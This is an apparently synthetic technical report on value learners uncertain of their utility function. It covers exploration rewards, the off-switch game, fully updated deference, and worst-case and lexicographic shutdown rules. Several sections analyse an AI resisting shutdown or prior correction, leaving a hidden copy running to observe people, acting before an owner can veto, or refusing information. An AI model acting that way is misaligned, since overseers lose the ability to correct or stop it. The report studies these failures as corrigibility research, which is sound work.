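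| Question | Information about the utility function (nats) | Information about the best action (nats) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which plant would you like? | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Which drawer do the pens go in? | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Do you need the papers? | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.1 |

Under the first rule, the agent asks about the plant, because that question has four equally likely answers and so gives the most information. Under the second, it asks about the pens, because it is already fairly sure what to do with the papers. Only the third rule leads it to ask about the papers, where a mistake would lose 11.

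The value of information is the right measure if this is the only decision the agent will ever make and its utilities are correct. It gives no weight to resolving uncertainty that doesn't affect that decision. If the designers later let the agent buy plants without having told it to expect this, the answers to its earlier questions won't help it choose one. Unlike the amount of information in an answer, the value of information also depends on the relative scale the designers gave the candidate utilities.

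Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm is closest to the first rule because it counts ruling out any reward equally, whether or not that reward would lead to a different plan. Villin and colleagues' method ignores differences between rewards that don't affect any available plan. It therefore behaves more like the other two rules, although it weighs information by the worst possible loss rather than the average loss.

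In some cases all three rules agree. Suppose the agent can ask either an owner who is right 90% of the time or an assistant who is right 80% of the time. If it asked the owner and then reversed one answer in eight at random, it would get answers exactly as reliable as the assistant's. Asking the owner is therefore at least as good under every rule. The statistician David Blackwell developed this way of comparing experiments in the 1950s. The questions about the plant, the pens and the papers can't be ranked this way, because the agent can't use an answer to one of them to simulate an answer to another.

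### Rewards for learning

If designers worry that an agent will stop asking too early, they could reward it for exploring. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proposed many such "intrinsic rewards", which depend on what the agent experiences rather than on success at a task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, extend Blackwell's comparison from single questions to whole policies. By their definition, one policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time, its history can be used to reproduce whatever the other would have observed, to any accuracy and in every possible world. They then check whether the policies that maximise each intrinsic reward explore well.

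Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches off a display. Play leaves on the display, which shows random colours and digits that respond to the agent's buttons. The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing from watching it. In either mode, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

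One common intrinsic reward is surprise, measured by −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy maximising discounted surprise skips inspection, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. At the start, both modes show one of four equally likely symbols, for an expected surprise of 2 bits. After that, the active display adds another bit of surprise every time it changes, while the blank one adds none. The alarm is also at least as surprising to an agent that skipped inspection. Play therefore gives at least as much expected surprise as inspection at every step, so making the agent more patient can't make it prefer inspection. The same holds for a similar reward, "Square", which penalises the agent by the probability it gave to each observation.

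The papers example has the same problem. Before the first question, the agent gives "I need those" a probability of 0.26, so it expects 0.83 bits of surprise from the answer. Tossing a fair coin gives 1 bit, so an agent that chose actions to maximize expected surprise would toss a coin rather than ask its owner about the papers.

Other rewards fail on the alarm for related reasons. A reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation, favours play because the buttons still change the display. One reward for rare observations also favours play if the agent sums it over at least 64 steps.

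Rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs about the world works better, because a known source of randomness doesn't change those beliefs. Expected information gain, the quantity Inq's exploration rule is based on, favours inspection at every discount factor. So does the Brier gain, which sums the squared changes in the agent's probabilities.

However, some measures of belief change can reward an agent more for learning less. In another example, an agent can either learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. If its reward is the total absolute change in its probabilities, learning all four at once earns 1.875, while each bit learned separately earns 1. Without discounting, the agent therefore prefers to learn three bits separately, for a total of 3. Information gain ranks the options correctly, giving 4 bits for learning everything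 and 3 for the alternative.

Even information gain may not favour inspection if the agent doesn't discount the future. The prior over when the alarm rings has an entropy of 2 bits, and the agent expects to gain all of it eventually, with or without inspection. Inspection only provides some of that information sooner. After ten silent checks of the alarm, an agent that skipped inspection assigns only a 1 in 1,025 chance to the alarm ever ringing. Viteri and colleagues still count this as a failure because they require accuracy in every possible world, and the alarm could still ring however long the agent has waited.

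This problem doesn't arise when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive prior probability. Viteri and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a policy that explores strictly better then always has higher total information gain and higher total Brier gain. The result would cover a value learner with finitely many candidate utilities and descriptions of the world. It can fail with discounting, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would rather learn one bit now than two bits ten steps later.

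Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds. It adds up how badly a policy's history reproduces each experiment the agent could have run. No algorithm can calculate such a score in general. In a small planning study, a version that minimised the average error beat the Brier gain in 18 of 22 sets of worlds and lost in two. They do not claim that it is better in general, and they found no wins over the Brier gain in an earlier benchmark.

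Some situations have no policy that explores completely. Suppose the owner will answer one question, about either the deeds or the letters, and then leave for good. Whichever the agent asks about, it can't learn what the owner wants done with the other. Neither question explores better by Viteri and colleagues' standard, so the designers' scoring rule has to determine which uncertainty remains.

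## How the agent acts on uncertainty it cannot remove

Even well-chosen queries leave some doubt, and the agent still has to decide what to do with the papers. The remaining candidate utility functions may be observationally equivalent, the owner may have left, or asking again may lose more than the answer is worth.

### One averaged utility function

Dewey's rule scores a complete history H by Σ_U P(U | H) × U(H). Suppose the agent has reached history h and expects no later observation to change its probabilities. Then P(U | H) equals P(U | h) for every H that could follow, and the score becomes

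Ū(H) = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(H)

The weights are now constants, so the agent acts exactly like one designed with Ū as its single, known utility function.

In the papers example, the agent stops asking at odds of 36 to 1, and Ū is then 1 for tidying and 2.65 for shredding. An agent built with only these two numbers would also shred the papers.

The article *updated deference*, written around 2017, gives a more extreme example with two candidate utility functions, one that values paperclips and one that values staples. A universe filled half with each would probably score higher on the average of the two than anything people would plausibly do. If each utility is the share of the universe's matter made into the object it values, this universe scores 0.5 under both, while one where people make a normal amount of stationery scores almost 0. So the agent prefers its own plan to leaving things to people,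 even though it doesn't know which candidate is right.

An agent that averages over candidate utility functions splits the universe between them only if their utilities have diminishing returns. Otherwise, an agent that gives paperclips a probability of 0.51 fills the whole universe with paperclips, because that has an expected utility of 0.51 and an even split has 0.5.

### Where the caution comes from

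michaelcohen argues that the caution many people expect from an agent unsure of its utility function comes from expecting to learn more, not from the uncertainty itself. If the agent expects no update, it acts on the average of the utility functions it considers possible, however uncertain it is. The Alignment Forum dates his post to March 2023, but he probably wrote it in 2019, because a review of 2018–19 alignment work links to it.

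Two agents in the papers example both start at odds of 9 to 1, so they are equally uncertain. One can ask the owner, and it does. The other's owner has retired and can't be reached, so that agent shreds the papers at once for an expected utility of 1.7.

An agent that seeks only information can also be cautious. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that an agent maximising expected information gain avoids actions leading to inescapable traps.

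Still, a value learner waits because of the value of information, so expected information gain isn't quite the right measure of its caution. At 36 to 1, the agent still expects some information from another question, but it shreds anyway. An agent with nothing left to learn can also be careful if one candidate utility function assigns a large enough loss to an action. If shredding valued papers scores −100, an agent at 9 to 1 that can't ask expects a score of −7.3 from shredding, so it tidies.

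The caution that depends on learning doesn't last, because the expected information gain from the agent's own behaviour goes to zero. The post cites a "Theorem 5" for this without naming the paper. It may come from the paper by Orseau and colleagues that *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) cites for a related convergence result. The finite-entropy argument of Cohen and colleagues also leads to this limit.

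The post also claims that the gain falls "pretty fast". Rohin Shah objected that a limit doesn't show how fast the gain falls. michaelcohen replied that he believed the gains had a finite sum, which would make them shrink faster than 1/t. A finite sum doesn't quite guarantee this. If the agent can ask only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and gains 1/t on each of those days, the gains add up to about 1.64 but don't shrink faster than 1/t on the days when it asks. The finite sum does rule out a gain that stays above a fixed positive multiple of 1/t every day, because those gains would have an infinite sum.

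### The off-switch game

If doubt makes an agent wait for information, it might also make the agent let people switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled this idea as the off-switch game. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice, do nothing, or propose the hotel and let her decide. Doing nothing is worth 0. Rob doesn't know what the hotel is worth to Alice, but believes that she knows and will approve it only if its value isn't negative.

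If Rob thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30, so proposing is worth 18. In general, with U for the hotel's value to Alice,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of proposing, and the right side is the value of the better of Rob's other two options. Proposing is strictly better whenever Rob gives positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0.

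The advantage of proposing over booking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If asking Alice lowered utility by 1, Rob would book without asking in this case but would still ask in the first.

Alice may also give the wrong answer. Suppose she approves a hotel she dislikes, or rejects one she likes, with probability ε. With the range from −10 to 90, proposing is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 if ε is above about 1.2%. At ε = 2%, a rejection lowers the probability that she likes the hotel from 90% to about 16%. Rob would still want to book it, because Alice gains 45 on average if she likes it and loses only 5 on average if she doesn't.

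Rob doesn't violate Good's theorem here. Hearing Alice's opinion never lowers his expected utility as long as he can ignore it, but letting her decide removes an option, which can make him worse off. Neth points out that an agent can therefore value learning without being willing to defer.

The papers example has the same problem. Suppose the agent at 36 to 1 could let the owner veto the shredding, with no penalty for asking, and the owner decided correctly 80% of the time. Shredding immediately would be worth 2.65, but accepting the owner's decision would be worth only 2.50. Even though the agent knows the owner's error rate and uses it correctly, it would accept a veto only from an owner who was wrong less than about 13% of the time.

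Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior shouldn't defer to someone who is likely to be wrong. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard.

He also doubts that real agents will always want the information. Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would know that its updating could go wrong. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that rationality can require such an agent to refuse free, relevant evidence. This report assumes that the agent reads its evidence correctly, so the objection falls outside its scope, but designers of real systems can't ignore it.

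### When the person sees only part of the situation

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which they presented in 2025, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

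| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person can't tell from the question which code the assistant has. The person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected payoff is 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average. Asking about modern code is worth 2.5 on average, with the person agreeing to run it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

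If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, she could make the right decision every time, and the payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes, or if the person already knows everything relevant that it observes. But giving the person more but still incomplete information, or adding a limited communication channel, can make the best assistant defer less often, although neither lowers the expected payoff.

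In this model, the assistant and the person share a utility function, so she benefits when it acts alone. An agent that maximises Ū has the same reason to act without her, but she benefits only if Ū is close enough to what she wants.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn what the person wants only by letting her decide. *Updated deference* considers an agent that can learn first and act alone later. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

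Suppose an AI has three candidate utility functions. It is optimising U₁ when its programmers start walking towards the off switch. It believes the programmers tend to pursue whichever candidate is right, so it concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 0.5 each.

Suppose the best outcome for each candidate scores 1 under that candidate and 0 under the others. The best compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 0.6 under both. Without the AI, people would reach an outcome that scores 0.8 under whichever candidate is right.

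| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep optimising U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 0.5 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0.5 |
| Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃ | 0.6 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 0.8 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which candidate is right, then optimise it | 0.95 |

If the AI had only the first five options, it would shut down. It optimises better than people do, but they know what to aim for. The sixth option combines their knowledge with its ability and loses only a little from the delay (0.05 here). The AI resists being switched off while it is still uncertain because it expects to resolve the uncertainty by observing people.

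The designers might try to remove the sixth option by making the right candidate impossible to learn. But the AI was willing to shut down only because people's behaviour depended on which candidate was right. Suppose instead that people are equally likely to bring about any given outcome x whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and call that probability q(x). Shutting down is then worth

Σ_x q(x) × Ū(x) ≤ the maximum of Ū(x) over all outcomes x

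If the AI can bring about every outcome that people can, it does at least as well by optimising Ū as by shutting down. In the example, optimising Ū is worth 0.6, so shutting down is worth at most 0.6.

People might also reveal what they want only once the AI is off. The AI would then have a reason to shut down, but a better reason to leave a hidden copy running to watch them.

The same reasoning applies to the learning rule. In the scanner example, an agent at odds of 19 to 1 expected 1.4 from scanning and shredding and 1 from tidying, while an agent at 9 to 1 tidied. Suppose the designers notice that they gave the first agent a bad prior and try to move its odds to 9 to 1. If the agent doesn't treat their attempt as evidence about the owner, it expects to lose 0.4 by letting them, so it would accept any smaller loss to stop them.

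### Whether an agent with the right beliefs needs to defer

Ivan Vendrov argues that updated deference is a weak objection to giving agents uncertainty about utilities, and Shah doesn't find it compelling either. In the comments on michaelcohen's post, Shah says the real difficulties are finding a prior that is sure to include the truth and interpreting observations correctly as evidence about utilities. If both were solved, he thinks maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the agent would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible".

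Paul Christiano replies to this defence that the learning procedure must then be right in the limit, which is a demanding condition. The two standing assumptions remove Shah's difficulties, yet the agent in the scanner example still keeps its prior odds forever. Its final utility function is right only if the designers happened to choose suitable odds, or if the difference doesn't matter to the owner. Where evidence does separate the candidates, the agent may stop collecting it early, as it does at 36 to 1. It is right to stop by its own prior, and Shah's claim holds if the designers would endorse that prior.

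Shah seems right about where the difficulties lie. But people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got the prior or the interpretation of evidence wrong, and the agent's uncertainty may not help then. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it a reason to listen to people about colours, but not to their objections to the paperclips if every utility function it considers possible favours paperclips.

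A commenter on *updated deference* argues that shutdown could be more attractive to an AI because people would probably go on to use later AI systems, perhaps an improved version of the same one, rather than continue unaided. If the AI expected this to score 0.97 in the example, it would prefer shutdown to its sixth option, which scores 0.95. However, it would have to trust a successor it hasn't seen. The commenter would also like a button that turns the AI off without leaving the decision to it.

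The article suggests looking for an agent that believes its reasoning about its utility function will remain wrong even after it accounts for people's objections. An ordinary agent would update on an objection and then trust its new conclusion. The article compares the proposed agent's belief to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Nobody had turned the suggestion into a working design when the article appeared.

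### Choosing by the worst case

An agent can also choose the action whose lowest utility across the remaining candidates is highest, rather than averaging over them. Tidying scores 1 under both candidates, while shredding can score −10, so this agent tidies at any odds, including 36 to 1.

Over 37 offices in which the agent reaches 36 to 1, one owner on average values the papers. The totals, leaving out the questions already asked, are:

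| Rule | 36 offices with worthless papers | One office with valued papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging: shred | 108 | −10 | 98 |
| Worst case: tidy | 36 | 1 | 37 |

An agent that averages does better overall but sacrifices one owner's papers. If it instead chooses for the worst case, it saves those papers but gives up an average of 1.65 per office and leaves 36 owners with a pile of rubbish.

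It also removes the agent's reason to ask questions. If the owner values the papers, no plan can score more than 1. Tidying at once guarantees 1, while any plan that might shred the papers after a wrong answer scores less than 1 if the owner values them. The agent therefore turns down a question if it would have to act on the answer, even when asking doesn't lower its score. A perfectly reliable answer wouldn't raise its guaranteed score, so the agent protects the owner without ever learning what they want.

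Another version minimises the worst loss W, which is 2 for tidying at once and 11 for shredding at once. If the agent plans to ask up to two questions and shred only if both answers are "they can go", it loses 1.08 on average if the papers are worthless and 0.68 if the owner values them, including the loss from asking. The worse of these is still below 2, so this agent does ask. But the rule ignores how probable each candidate is. If the agent reconsiders after two favourable answers, both candidates are still possible, so the calculation is unchanged and it asks again. It would go on asking forever unless it committed to a plan at the start.

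Worst-case rules are also sensitive to which candidates the designers include. If they added one that gives tidying −20 and shredding 3, an agent that maximises its lowest utility would shred, even if the new candidate had a probability of one in a million. Ignoring candidates below some probability avoids this, but the agent's choice then depends on the cut-off. At 5%, the agent ignores "valued", which has odds of 36 to 1 against it (about 2.7%), and shreds, while at 1% it still counts "valued" and tidies.

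*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed risk-averse planning for a related problem. The agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about the one they intended, then plans cautiously over the remaining possibilities. In the papers example, a simple risk-averse rule gives weight λ to an action's worst score and 1 − λ to its average score. At 36 to 1, the agent tidies if λ is above 0.13, and at 9 to 1 it tidies if λ is above 0.06. By setting λ, the designers can choose how much average utility to give up for safety. But Neth warns that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information, because they also give extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead them.

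### Proportional say and incomplete preferences

Both averaging and worst-case choice depend on the relative scale of the candidate utility functions, which behaviour may not reveal. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) instead proposes "proportional say", the principle that an ethical theory should influence the outcome in proportion to its probability, whatever the scale of its rewards.

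One simple way to apply this idea to the papers example is to rescale each candidate so that its worse action scores 0 and its better action scores 1. The agent then shreds the papers whenever they are more likely than not to be worthless, including at odds of 36 to 1. Doubling one candidate's units no longer changes the decision, but the agent ignores how much worse it is to wrongly shred the papers than to wrongly keep them. At odds of 9 to 4, it would shred papers that an averaging agent would tidy.

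Another option is for the agent to prefer one action to another only when it is better under every remaining candidate. The agent's preferences would then be incomplete, because tidying is better under one candidate and shredding under the other. It would have no decision even at 36 to 1, so the designers would have to add a default, such as leaving the papers where they are. Under this rule, the agent has no reason to shred while any doubt remains, but with enough candidates it may have to use the default for almost everything.

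*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues for agents with incomplete preferences because people have them too. For example, an owner may be unable to compare keeping old letters with keeping photographs. If the agent forces a choice, the owner may pick the letters one day and the photographs the next. An agent that assumes complete preferences would read these reversals as mistakes and might then trust the owner's judgement less.

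One proposal for shutdown is to give the agent lexicographic utilities. Obeying a shutdown instruction then comes before everything else, and the agent uses its ordinary utility function only to choose among actions that obey the instruction. No gain from finishing the task can justify ignoring it. The agent with odds of 36 to 1 therefore stops if the owner tells it to, however confident it is that the owner is mistaken.

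As in the veto example, the agent loses some expected utility by stopping for an owner who may be mistaken, so its ordinary utility function gives it a reason to shred the papers before the owner can speak. Benavoli and colleagues require that the agent not prevent the shutdown instruction, and they claim that their approach meets this and their other requirements. In the office example, the ban would have to cover rushing to shred the papers before the owner speaks, as well as disabling the button.
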